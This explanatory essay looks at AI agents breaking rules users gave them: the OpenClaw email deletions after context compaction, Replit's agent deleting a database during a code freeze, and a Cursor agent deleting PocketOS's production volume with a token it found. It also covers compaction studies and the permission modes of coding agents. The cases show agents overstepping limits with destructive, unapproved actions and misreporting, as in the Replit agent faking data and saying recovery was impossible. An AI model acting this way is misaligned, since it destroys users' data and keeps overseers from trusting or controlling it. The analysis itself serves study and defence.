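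An ordinary chat would not have shown the change. Clawdbot (2026), the project's documentation from January under its earlier name, lists two places where a user could find out, a message in verbose mode, which displays extra technical detail, and a count of compactions in the agent's status, which the user had to request. An undated copy that uses the name OpenClaw lists the same two, so they probably applied in February as well. The phone still displayed Yue's instruction above the agent's replies. As with the Royal Majesty's silent fallback, the system had changed without any change to the display the user was looking at.

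A more prominent notice would have told Yue that compaction had taken place, but not that the summary omitted her rule. She would still have had to read the summary to find that out, or restate the rule as a precaution.

### Yue's explanation and its rivals

Yue offered the compaction explanation in a reply on X. Windows Central, Tom's Hardware and TechBriefly repeated it without citing a session log or anyone who had examined one. OpenClaw stores both the full conversation and the summary, so someone with those files could check whether compaction came before the first deletion and whether the summary contained the rule.

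The agent's apology doesn't show whether Yue's instruction was still in its context while it was deleting. When she confronted it, it replied that it had violated her instruction and that she was right to be upset. But she had just told it that it was deleting emails without her approval, so a model that no longer had the original text could have produced the same apology.

Another X user suspected that standing instructions had encouraged the agent to be proactive. Yue answered that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" text she could find in the agent's instruction files. She added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." If the software reloads those files as it does the agent's memory file, a line she missed could have survived the compaction that removed her rule. Both explanations could be true, because the agent would have lost the rule restraining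 it while keeping a line that encouraged it to act.

A third possibility, though this is conjecture, is that the agent carried over permission Yue had given for other accounts. It was already archiving mail in those accounts when she added the new inbox with a stricter rule. If a summary described all of this as one clean-up job, the agent could have applied the earlier permission to the new inbox too.

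### Unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest which ones to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens (typically words or parts of words), the software compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

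The researchers ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five wordings of the scripted message. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

Those figures give rough values for the two probabilities. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing, so p₀ was about 37% per session. It deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the rule was still present, so p₁ was about 8%. The second estimate is based on only two sessions with deletions and could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Both estimates apply only to this agent, and Yue's may have behaved differently.

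Wang and colleagues also tried restating the rule in the first message after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes. The number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Since only the restatement differed, the missing rule contributed to the deletions, but the remaining 13 sessions suggest it was probably not the only cause. In the researchers' example session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads such a summary has a new goal as well as a missing restriction, and it might take "continue" as the permission it was supposed to wait for. The earlier figure of zero comes from a stage before anyone had told the agent to continue, so that message may account for part of the increase.

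The experiment makes Yue's explanation considerably more credible because it reproduces the failure with a similar instruction and a summarising prompt that the researchers chose to match the incident. However, it cannot show that her agent failed for the same reason.

### How often summaries drop a rule

The inbox test used a single rule. To measure more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules on matters such as what an agent may do and how it should work, and inserted each into 50 long conversations. They repeated this for ordinary chat, work with tools, and extended research. Several programs then compacted the conversations, and a separate model judged whether each rule was still there. On average, 17% of the rules survived.

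Retention varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the setting. In tool-use sessions, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and declined as the sessions grew longer. A user who tests a rule on a small job will therefore tend to overestimate how well it holds on a large one, even if both jobs trigger compaction.

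Careful wording helped only a little. With the best-performing open model and prompt, introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised retention in tool-use sessions from 24% to 38%. Repeating the rule also helped, but the benefit levelled off.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real work. They used a model to extract 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction in 44 recorded coding sessions with agents. The next summary kept 81% of them. The measured loss was 24.5% instead of 19% with a second judging model, so the exact figure depends somewhat on the judge.

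The summaries lost some types of requirement far more often than others, dropping 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Yue's rule belongs with the last two groups. The categories are small, since the 269 requirements are spread over seven of them, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few unusual cases. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover much of what it was building by rereading its own files, whereas a rule about what not to touch often exists only in the conversation.

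The difference between 17% and 81% has several plausible causes. Wang and colleagues mostly tested open models, and they inserted rules into conversations about something else. A summary would be less likely to include an isolated rule than a requirement the user and agent have been working with. Salle and colleagues also counted product features, which summaries usually keep. For prohibitions alone, their retention rate falls to about 63%. These results suggest that a typed "don't touch this" will be lost in a single compaction at least a third of the time, and possibly much more often.

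Long sessions go through many compactions. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on a programming benchmark that stated three anti-cheating rules only once, at the start. Although the prompt for each summary asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule does not return unless someone restates it. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, so a user's experience with one model is a poor guide to another.

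A lost rule does not always lead to a violation. In the benchmark runs where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so the missing text cannot have caused them to start. Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the coding agents in the 44 real sessions broke the rules their summaries had dropped.

### What has changed in OpenClaw

After the incident, Yue's agent wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. It also promised that the deletion would not happen again. Tom's Hardware noted that text in this file effectively survives compaction, which makes it a better place for a rule than the chat. But the rule is still text for the model to read, and the promise does not strengthen it.

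OpenClaw's current documentation describes several protections for users' messages. When a conversation is too long to summarise whole, the software reserves a quarter of the summariser's input for the user's older messages. It also keeps a copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions. New installations default to a "safeguard" mode that checks each summary for pending requests, among other things, and can request a corrected summary. If the corrections fail, a warning appears even for users who have turned off compaction notices. In the control interface, a line marked "Context compacted" can show how much shorter the conversation has become.

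The page does not mention Yue, so it's unclear whether her case prompted any of this. Some of it may predate the incident, since a version of the documentation from just before then (OpenClaw, 2026) already mentions a setting for the compaction mode.

The copy of the active request would probably have helped her, because her rule was part of that request. A rule given in an earlier request may not be protected this way. The software can also still remove older messages without summarising them or adding a notice to the chat. This happens when an automatic summary times out and there is no earlier one to reuse. Recent messages and the pending request are kept, but a standing rule from the previous day could be lost.

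All of these measures make the rule more likely to stay in the model's context. Wang and colleagues did this with a small separate model that reads only the user's messages, lists the rules it finds, and attaches the list to every summary. This method preserved more than 90% of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, the share of choices that complied with the rule rose from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

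In the terms used above, these measures keep an agent at p₁ instead of p₀, but p₁ is not zero. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the deletion as evidence that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue had asked only for suggestions about this inbox, which required the agent to read her mail but not to delete it. If the agent had had read-only access to that account, the mail service would have refused its delete commands even if it had still lost her rule.

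## The Replit code freeze and the PocketOS rules

Yue's rule had probably left her agent's context before the deletion. In two other cases, the agents repeated the users' rules back after breaking them, which suggests the rules were still in their context. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin told Replit's coding agent that his project was in a code freeze, but the agent deleted the database behind his live service. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, although Cursor and PocketOS had both given it written safety rules.

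Both users relied on written instructions that could not stop a deletion. It is less clear that both believed they had put the agent into a safe mode.

### A freeze declared in conversation

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and an agent writes it. On 18 July 2025, he posted that Replit had deleted his entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown". Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

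Lemkin had given the agent more than one instruction. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he told it not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". That wording comes from Lemkin's screenshots of the agent's admissions, so it may not be exactly what he typed.

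The code freeze probably existed only in the conversation, though a reader of Fortune's account could easily take it for a lock in the software. Fortune described the system as being in a designated "code and action freeze", a protective measure meant to prevent changes to production systems. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, including a planning-only mode, in which an agent discusses work without carrying it out. Replit would have had little reason to announce that mode if users could already stop the agent from making changes.

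Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible, which he seems to have believed. But The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The documentation said that a rollback affects the "development environment", so a reader might have doubted that it covered a live database. Fortune reported that the data was recovered. Lemkin had relied on the agent that caused the loss to tell him whether he could undo it, much as the Royal Majesty's officers checked their GPS against a map that used the same GPS.

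### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on what PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, called "a routine task in our staging environment", a separate copy of the service for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Crane published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

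To do this, the agent needed an API token, which gives a program access to a service much as a password does for a person. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request called volumeDelete. In nine seconds, the request deleted the volume that held the production database, which customers were using.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane and Railway agree on this, which makes the case different from a misunderstood command.

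Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it listed the rules it had broken. One was never to guess. Another was not to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Crane wrote that these matched both PocketOS's own project rules and Cursor's documented system prompt, the standing instructions that Cursor gives the model. He concluded that both safeguards had "failed simultaneously."

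The quoted rules gave him less protection than that word implies. One rule covered irreversible commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. It did not mention databases or volumes, and a request to a hosting company is not a Git command. A competent employee would still see that a rule against irreversible changes to code applies even more strongly to a customer database, and the agent made the same argument in its reply afterwards. The rule against guessing works only if the model can tell when it is guessing, as a commenter pointed out on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. According to its reply, the agent had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging.

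### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He wrote that he had no idea it could also delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had known. He also complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations, environments or resources, so that every token was "effectively root", with unlimited authority.

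Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disputed part of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens for an account, a workspace, or a project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

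If those options existed when Crane made the token, he was wrong about environments. He seems to have been right about operations, because Abdelwahab's list includes no token that can change domains but not delete volumes. Railway's fourth kind of access has finer permissions, but it is for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion, but it might not have suited Crane's purpose, since managing a live service's domains presumably requires access to production.

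Railway's API, the interface that programs use, carried out the deletion immediately and permanently, while its website would have made the deletion harder and allowed 48 hours to undo it. In the Hacker News thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, jeremyccrane wrote that the website requires several confirmations and a typed phrase for destructive actions, and asked why an API key could skip them. Other commenters answered that programs call an API without a person present, so the agent would have supplied the confirmation itself.

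That is a good objection to asking for the word DELETE, which an agent can type as easily as a person can. It doesn't apply to the confirmation Crane had proposed in his post, which would be one that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent by text message. A delay also avoids the problem, because Railway doesn't need to know whether a person or a program sent the request.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer made the same kind of request and also deleted production data. The customer had two volumes in conflict and deleted the wrong one through volumeDelete (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the website and that the API documentation warned of permanent deletion.

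Deleting a volume was thus reversible on the website but irreversible through the API, so someone who had learned the rule on the website would have learned the wrong rule for the API. Such inconsistency is a familiar cause of mode errors. At Strasbourg, the effect of entering the digits 33 depended on the active descent mode. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, reports that the company removed the difference between its website and API by making API deletions reversible for 48 hours too.

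### Whether the data came back

When Crane published his account, he thought he had lost three months of data. Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, so deleting the volume seemed to have deleted the backups too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. He spent that Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

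Railway later recovered the database. According to Abdelwahab, the customer was back "with all their data". The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the website, but Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

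Techzine reports instead that Railway could not fully recover data from the past few months. This matches Crane's first post, but both he and Railway later contradicted it. Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* puts the final loss at 46 minutes of data but gives no source. Crane's and Railway's later statements are better evidence than either article, and they support a full or nearly full recovery.

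### Whether either founder was wrong about a mode

Lemkin's case looks like the clearest example of a mode that never existed. He declared a code freeze, but Replit probably had no such mode, and the agent kept making changes.

But a manager who announces a code freeze to programmers often doesn't lock anything either. The programmers know what the phrase means and stop making changes. Lemkin may have expected the same of the agent. In a post quoted by The Stack, he asked how anyone could use Replit in production "if it ignores all orders", which is how people complain about disobedience rather than a setting that failed.

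If Lemkin thought Replit's software would block a change, he was confused about the mode. If he thought the agent would choose not to make one, he knew roughly what he had done but overestimated how reliably the agent would comply. His public statements fit both errors. Before the deletion, a researcher could have told them apart by asking him what would happen if the agent tried to edit a file. "Replit would stop it" would show mode confusion, while "it wouldn't try" would show misplaced trust. It is hard to tell which error he made after the deletion, because people who have just lost a database will describe their earlier beliefs in light of that loss.

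Crane's beliefs are harder to classify. He told Leib, "I thought we were protected", and on Hacker News jeremyccrane wrote that the company had followed all of Cursor's rules and "thought we had protected all API keys". He may have believed that several layers of protection, some of them only text, stood between the agent and his data. After the deletion, Crane correctly wrote that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", but that doesn't show what he thought when he set the agent to work.

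He did not know what the token allowed, and that explains more of what happened. A person can make that mistake and still understand that a model may ignore its instructions. The mistake would also have exposed PocketOS to a faulty script or a thief who found the file. This was a false belief about a credential, and if it counted as mode confusion, so would almost any misunderstanding of a computer.

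The word "staging" comes closer to naming a mode. Crane described the agent as working in the staging environment, which on Railway is a real environment where actions are not supposed to reach production. But the token worked across the whole account, so "in staging" described only where the agent's task was and did not limit what the agent could change. Anyone who thought the agent was confined to staging would have been wrong about the state it was operating in, though Crane has not said he thought this.

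A rumour would change this assessment if it were true. A Hacker News commenter wrote that Crane had claimed on X that the agent was in plan mode, and Clauday repeats the claim. By Crane's account, Cursor markets its Plan Mode as restricting the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. In his long post, Crane criticises that marketing but never says that his own agent was in Plan Mode. If it was, he had selected a real mode and reasonably expected it to work as advertised, so the fault would lie with the product. Crane cites a precedent from December 2025, when a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the software enforced Plan Mode.

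### Agent error, excessive access and poor backups

Most of the Hacker News commenters blamed Crane, rather than a mode or Cursor, because he had left a powerful token where an agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. A third explanation is that the model made a bad decision, and that a better model would have stopped and asked.

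These explanations are compatible because each describes a necessary condition for the data loss. If the agent had reported the credential mismatch instead of trying to fix it, it would not have taken the token from its file. If the token had allowed only domain changes, Railway would have refused the request. If PocketOS had kept an independent copy from that morning, it would have lost only a few hours of bookings. The antjanlaban case shows that excessive access and a missing undo can be enough to cause a loss even without an agent.

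Agent error is the least useful of the three for deciding what to do next. Abdelwahab argued that agents lack a sense of how much damage a command can do and tend to continue after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. He works for the company whose API carried out the deletion, so he had a reason to emphasise the agent's role. Even if he was right, users can't repair the model, but they can restrict its token and keep a copy of the database somewhere else.

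Mode confusion could explain an earlier stage, when somebody leaves the access open and the backups unchecked. A person who thinks an agent is frozen has less reason to restrict its access or check the backups. This explanation is plausible for Lemkin if he thought the freeze blocked the agent from making changes. It is weaker for Crane, because he would have removed the token if he had known what it could do, whatever he thought about the written rules.

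### How often agents break a rule they can read

Two incidents cannot show how common such breaches are, because they became famous for being disasters and nobody counted the freezes that agents respected. Several experiments from 2026 measured breach rates.

*Concordat* (2026) tested agents that had to get a customer's explicit yes before changing anything in a database. An ordinary agent running Haiku, Anthropic's small model, made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 task runs (about 23%) when the customers in the test pressured it. With OpenAI's gpt-4.1, it did so in 13 of 50 tasks. With cooperative customers, the Haiku agent broke the rule in none of 50 tasks. The much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 also never broke it in a partial run of 20 tasks, though that run used a looser test.

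The contrast between difficult and easy customers matters more here than the exact rates. A user who tests a rule when the agent is under no pressure to break it will see perfect compliance and learn little about what the agent does under pressure. At PocketOS, the credential mismatch may have created that kind of pressure, because it kept the agent from finishing its task.

Many of the breaches also didn't show up in the results. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave 8 of them full marks because the database ended in the correct state. A user who checks only the outcome would count those 8 as successes. Pilots with a false belief about the autothrottle had the same problem, because every normal takeoff seemed to confirm the belief.

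*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) rules out forgetting more directly. In its experiments, agents moved files under a rule against moving locked ones, and their first observation listed which files were locked. When they acted without reasoning first, they still broke the rule in 12.8% of attempts with one small Qwen model and 10.1% with another, counting only files whose lock had not changed since that observation. These breaches appeared only after some other file's lock had changed. The updates may have interfered with the agents' use of facts that were still true, but the researchers didn't test this.

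Reasoning helped a great deal. The agent on the older model moved unlocked files about nine times as often as locked ones without reasoning, and over 100 times as often with it. Both models are far smaller than the one that deleted Crane's volume, so their rates are weak evidence about his agent, but they do show that an agent can break a rule it can see.

A model can also read a rule but lack the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) added an organisation's rules to the prompt but withheld the details needed to tell whether a particular action would break them. The violation rate in the risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, a large improvement, but the remaining rate is still too high for a safeguard. Crane's agent may have been in a similar position. If it really misidentified the volume as a staging one, the rule "don't touch production" would not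 have stopped it.

### Why 99.9% compliance is not a mode

An agent can be much more reliable than any of these and still break a rule fairly often over a long task. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent complies with a prohibition in 99.9% of the actions where it could break it, and that each action is independent of the others. If p is the chance of a breach in one action, the chance of at least one breach in n actions is

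1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The table gives the same calculation for other invented rates.

| Illustrative compliance per action | 20 actions | 200 actions | 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 100%, as in a mode that works | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the last row stays the same as the task grows. In the other rows, an agent that is ten times more reliable can do a task about ten times as long at the same risk. People also tend to give more reliable agents longer tasks, which would offset some of the improvement.

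Experience also misleads, because a user who watches the 99.9% agent take 200 risky actions has an 82% chance of seeing no breach. To be 95% confident that the breach rate is below one in a thousand, the user would need to see about 3,000 risky actions in a row without a breach. Few people watch that closely, and anyone who looked only at results in the *Concordat* test would have missed more than half of the breaches in that first run.

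The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tested agents that arrange care on behalf of patients, found that failures were "systematic, not random". Agents read the instructions on consent in 76% of runs, yet often broke them. Across seven difficult scenarios, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, but all 52 failed the strict test because each scenario contained one permission that almost all the agents missed. In *Computation, Not Memory*, agents that acted without reasoning broke the rule more often as a task went on.

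Clustering can make the 18% too high or too low. Suppose the average is still one breach per thousand actions, but 99 tasks in 100 carry no risk and in the remaining one the agent breaks the rule in a tenth of its actions. Over 200 actions, a breach is almost certain in the risky task and impossible in the others, so a randomly chosen task has about a 1% chance of a breach, not 18%. Most users would never see a failure, but a user with the risky task would see one nearly every time, and running the task again or having a second copy of the same agent check the first would not help much.

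An enforced setting can also fail if someone misconfigures it or the software has a bug, but its failures do not accumulate with every action the model takes.

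## Permission modes in coding agents

Lemkin probably had no freeze mode to switch on, but two other coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, offer several permission modes. A user who wants an agent to read a project without changing it can select one of these modes or type "only read, change nothing".

Selecting a mode is usually safer than typing an instruction, but a mode's name doesn't show what enforces it. Claude Code and Codex both have a planning mode, in which the agent should investigate and propose changes without making them. Claude Code normally blocks edits in this mode, while Codex's planning mode appears to be an instruction that the product adds on the user's behalf.

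### Six modes in Claude Code

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed six modes. In some, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing project files, and common file commands | The user decides |
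| Plan | Reading, and shell commands that the classifier approves | Software normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, editing project files, and whatever else the classifier approves | The classifier blocks them |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions the user approved in advance | Software refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions still need approval |

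In a terminal, the user presses Shift+Tab to step through the modes, and a status bar shows the current one, such as "plan mode on". In the code editor VS Code, the user clicks a label below the message to switch modes. Anthropic warns that asking Claude in the chat to change the mode doesn't work.

Some modes allow more than their labels suggest. For example, "Accept edits on" also lets the agent delete files inside the project, because the mode approves the `rm` command there.

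The default starting mode has changed too. When Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. By September, sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, and according to the later page *Permission modes*, newer versions start in it on every plan. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, and people who had chosen another default keep it. But someone who learned in spring that the agent always asks, and never changed a setting, could be wrong by autumn because the software updated itself.

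VS Code saves a user's choice of Manual, accept edits or auto for later sessions, but applies plan and bypass only to the current conversation. This is cautious for bypass, but a user who chose plan may start the next conversation in a mode that permits more. A team can make plan the default in a project's settings file, but the VS Code extension doesn't read that file when it chooses a starting mode, so two colleagues with identical copies of the project may start in different modes.

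Auto mode also covers subagents, which the main agent launches to do parts of a task. The classifier reviews a subagent's assignment before it starts, its actions as it works, and its report at the end. In this mode, Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in the subagent's definition. A developer who set a subagent to plan mode and expected it to run that way would be wrong whenever the main session was in auto mode.

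### Two settings in Codex

*Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's guide to Codex, distinguishes the sandbox mode, which limits what the agent's commands can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask before acting. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running programs. On the user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so they apply to a script that deletes files in an unusual way as well as to an ordinary delete command.

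The main sandbox modes are read-only, workspace-write and full access. In the usual preset, the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but must ask before it edits anything outside the folder or uses the network. The sandbox keeps Git's record of the project's history read-only even within the project folder, which protects the evidence a user would need to check the agent's work.

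Codex users change permission settings with the `/permissions` command or, in the Codex app, with a selector. OpenAI lists the selector's options as default permissions, full access and "Custom (config.toml)". The custom option names a settings file, so the user has to open that file to learn what the agent may do. Defaults in the file also apply to later sessions. *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes an `/agent` command that opens a subagent's thread. This lets the user inspect the subagent's work but doesn't show its limits.

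Each of the two settings is hard to interpret without the other. "Never ask" lets Codex do anything without approval when it has full access, but combining it with a read-only sandbox is the strictest configuration, because Codex can only read and cannot request more access.

The ordinary read-only preset is looser, because Codex may still ask to make an edit. The user usually answers these requests, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that users can turn on to have a reviewer agent answer for them, even when the main agent is in read-only mode. The reviewer's policy can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions, so a model could approve an edit in a session that the user had set to read-only.

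### Three products with a plan mode

Planning mode in Claude Code combines an instruction with an enforced setting. Claude Code tells the model to plan without editing and blocks any edits the model attempts anyway. By default, the classifier reviews shell commands separately if auto mode is available, and otherwise the user has to approve any that do more than read. If the classifier applies its usual rules during planning, it might allow a shell command that rewrites a project file, since those rules allow local file operations in the project.

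In one situation, plan mode relies only on the instruction. Anthropic explains that if a user starts a terminal session with an option that makes bypass mode available without entering it, Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks in that session, and an edit that the model attempts while planning runs without a prompt. Anthropic lists the same status-bar label, "plan mode on", whether or not the blocks apply. This fails the test that Andre and Degani applied to the cruise control, because an attempted edit can have different results under the same label.

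Codex's planning mode seems to consist only of an instruction to the model. OpenAI's *prompt (#9928)*, a January 2026 change to Codex's source code, adds a sentence saying that the model "must not perform any mutating or execution actions" in Plan Mode. The change doesn't show whether anything else enforces this rule. *Planning Mode in Practice* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide from March, states that no sandbox blocks changes in this mode, but that the model almost always obeys. OpenAI may have changed the product since then. However, OpenAI also advises users who want to plan without making changes to switch to read-only mode, which suggests that Plan Mode doesn't block changes itself.

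Cursor, the editor PocketOS used, has had confirmed failures of its Plan mode. In the forum thread *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged that the mode did not reliably stay read-only, especially in long conversations, where the model was more likely to "lose the planning mode constraint". The suggested remedies were to start a new chat and to word requests more clearly. In another thread, *GPT-5.3 Codex Spark jumps over Plan mode*, a team member called this a known issue and offered a rule file telling the model never to edit in Plan mode. The team member also said that a user had probably triggered the changes by answering "Yes" to the model's question about running the plan, even though Plan mode was still selected.

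This evidence doesn't show how often Cursor's Plan mode fails, and the company may have since fixed it. But these remedies would make little sense if software reliably blocked every edit. Users who selected Plan mode in that version had read the label and used the right control correctly, but they had little more protection than a typed instruction would have given them.

### "Only read, change nothing"

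Suppose a user opens Claude Code in auto mode and types that sentence. The gulf of execution seems narrow, because the user can state the goal in ordinary words and doesn't need to know that modes exist. But the sentence goes to the model, and the permission mode stays on auto.

Claude Code first checks any rules the user has set, then approves reads and ordinary edits to project files, and sends only the remaining actions to the classifier. If the model runs a shell command that would change something, the classifier can block it because of the sentence. But an ordinary edit to a project file is approved at the second step, so the classifier never compares it with what the user asked.

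In Manual mode, a permission prompt would have backed up the same instruction by letting the user refuse the edit. A person who got used to typing "change nothing" when Manual was the default has lost that backup if the session now starts in auto.

The gulf of evaluation is wide because the agent may reply that it will only read while the status bar shows "auto mode on". Many users will probably trust the reply, because it uses their own terms rather than the product's.

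Selecting plan mode is harder, because the user has to know that "plan" is the nearest mode to read-only and know to press Shift+Tab three times from auto, passing Manual and accept edits. Checking that the mode changed is easier, because the label changes to "plan mode on". The user still has to know what the label means and whether the session started with bypass available.

This table shows what happens if the model tries to edit an ordinary project file anyway. The entries apply if the user has added no other rules and, for Codex's plan mode, if Vaughan's description is still accurate.

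| What the user did | Result of an attempted edit | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the sentence in Claude Code, auto mode | The edit runs | Nothing outside the model |
| Typed it in Claude Code, Manual mode | A prompt appears | The user |
| Selected Claude Code's plan mode | Claude Code blocks the edit | Software |
| Selected plan mode in a terminal session with bypass available | The edit runs | Nothing outside the model |
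| Typed the sentence in Codex, usual preset | The edit runs | Nothing outside the model |
| Selected Codex's plan mode, usual preset | The edit runs | Nothing outside the model |
| Selected read-only in Codex | Codex requests approval | The user, or a reviewer agent |
| Selected read-only and "never ask" in Codex | The edit fails | The operating system |

Leaving plan mode can also be confusing. Shift+Tab normally switches to the next mode, but if Claude Code has just presented a plan for approval, the same keys approve it and Claude starts editing. A user who presses Shift+Tab to leave without approving the plan would make much the same error as the vi user who presses l in insert mode. Anthropic's later page advises pressing Esc first. If bypass mode is available, it comes directly after plan mode in the cycle, so one press switches from a mode meant for looking to one that skips nearly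 all checks.

### Reviewers that read the conversation

Limits that a user types in Claude Code are stronger because a classifier reads them as well as the agent. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send its changes to the shared copy of the project, the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push it would otherwise allow. The limit stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides that some condition for lifting it has been met. This protection would have been useful for a rule like Yue's.

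In conversation, users can restrict an agent more easily than they can give it permission. If a user writes "you can force-push", the agent is still blocked from force-pushing, which could overwrite shared history, because the user has to name the specific danger, such as the branch affected. An approval also normally covers only one action. Treating approvals more strictly is sensible because a misunderstood approval may lead to data loss, which is worse than the delay caused by a misunderstood restriction.

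But the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time it checks an action, rather than storing them as rules. Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. The agent may lose the same message at the same time, in which case both checks fail together, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot and GPS did once both were dead reckoning. The classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, so a limit written there should be less likely to be lost in compaction.

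Anthropic advises users who want "a hard guarantee" to add a deny rule instead. A deny rule blocks matching actions in every permission mode, including bypass, and doesn't depend on the conversation. It suits a limit like "don't push" better than one like "wait until I review before deploying", because it can't detect when the review is over. For the second kind of limit, the user could add an ask rule, which brings up a prompt each time, even in auto mode.

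"Hard guarantee" is a little strong for a deny rule. The rule matches a command as the agent writes it, and Anthropic acknowledges that with one optional feature, the agent can run commands in forms the rules don't match. User-installed add-ons can also approve some calls that a rule would deny. A sandbox is better when the user cares about a result, such as files staying unchanged, rather than about blocking one particular command.

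The classifier can also make mistakes when the message is still there. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Yan cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user. The mode then changes without a command, but the change is towards more caution and the prompts make it hard to miss.

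Codex's reviewer is narrower in scope and checks only actions that already need approval. Like Claude Code's classifier, it therefore doesn't examine ordinary edits inside the project. For high-risk actions, it checks whether the user has given enough authorisation. If the review breaks down or times out, the action doesn't run.

It is uncertain whether such reviewers reduce mode confusion. They bring the product closer to users' existing belief that stating a limit puts it into force. But each time a reviewer blocks a forbidden push, users have more reason to believe that every limit they type is enforced, including limits on actions the reviewer doesn't check.

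### Twenty-one proposals and five commercial agents

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for their own agents. In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat mode, its agent mode (which operates a remote browser), and Codex.

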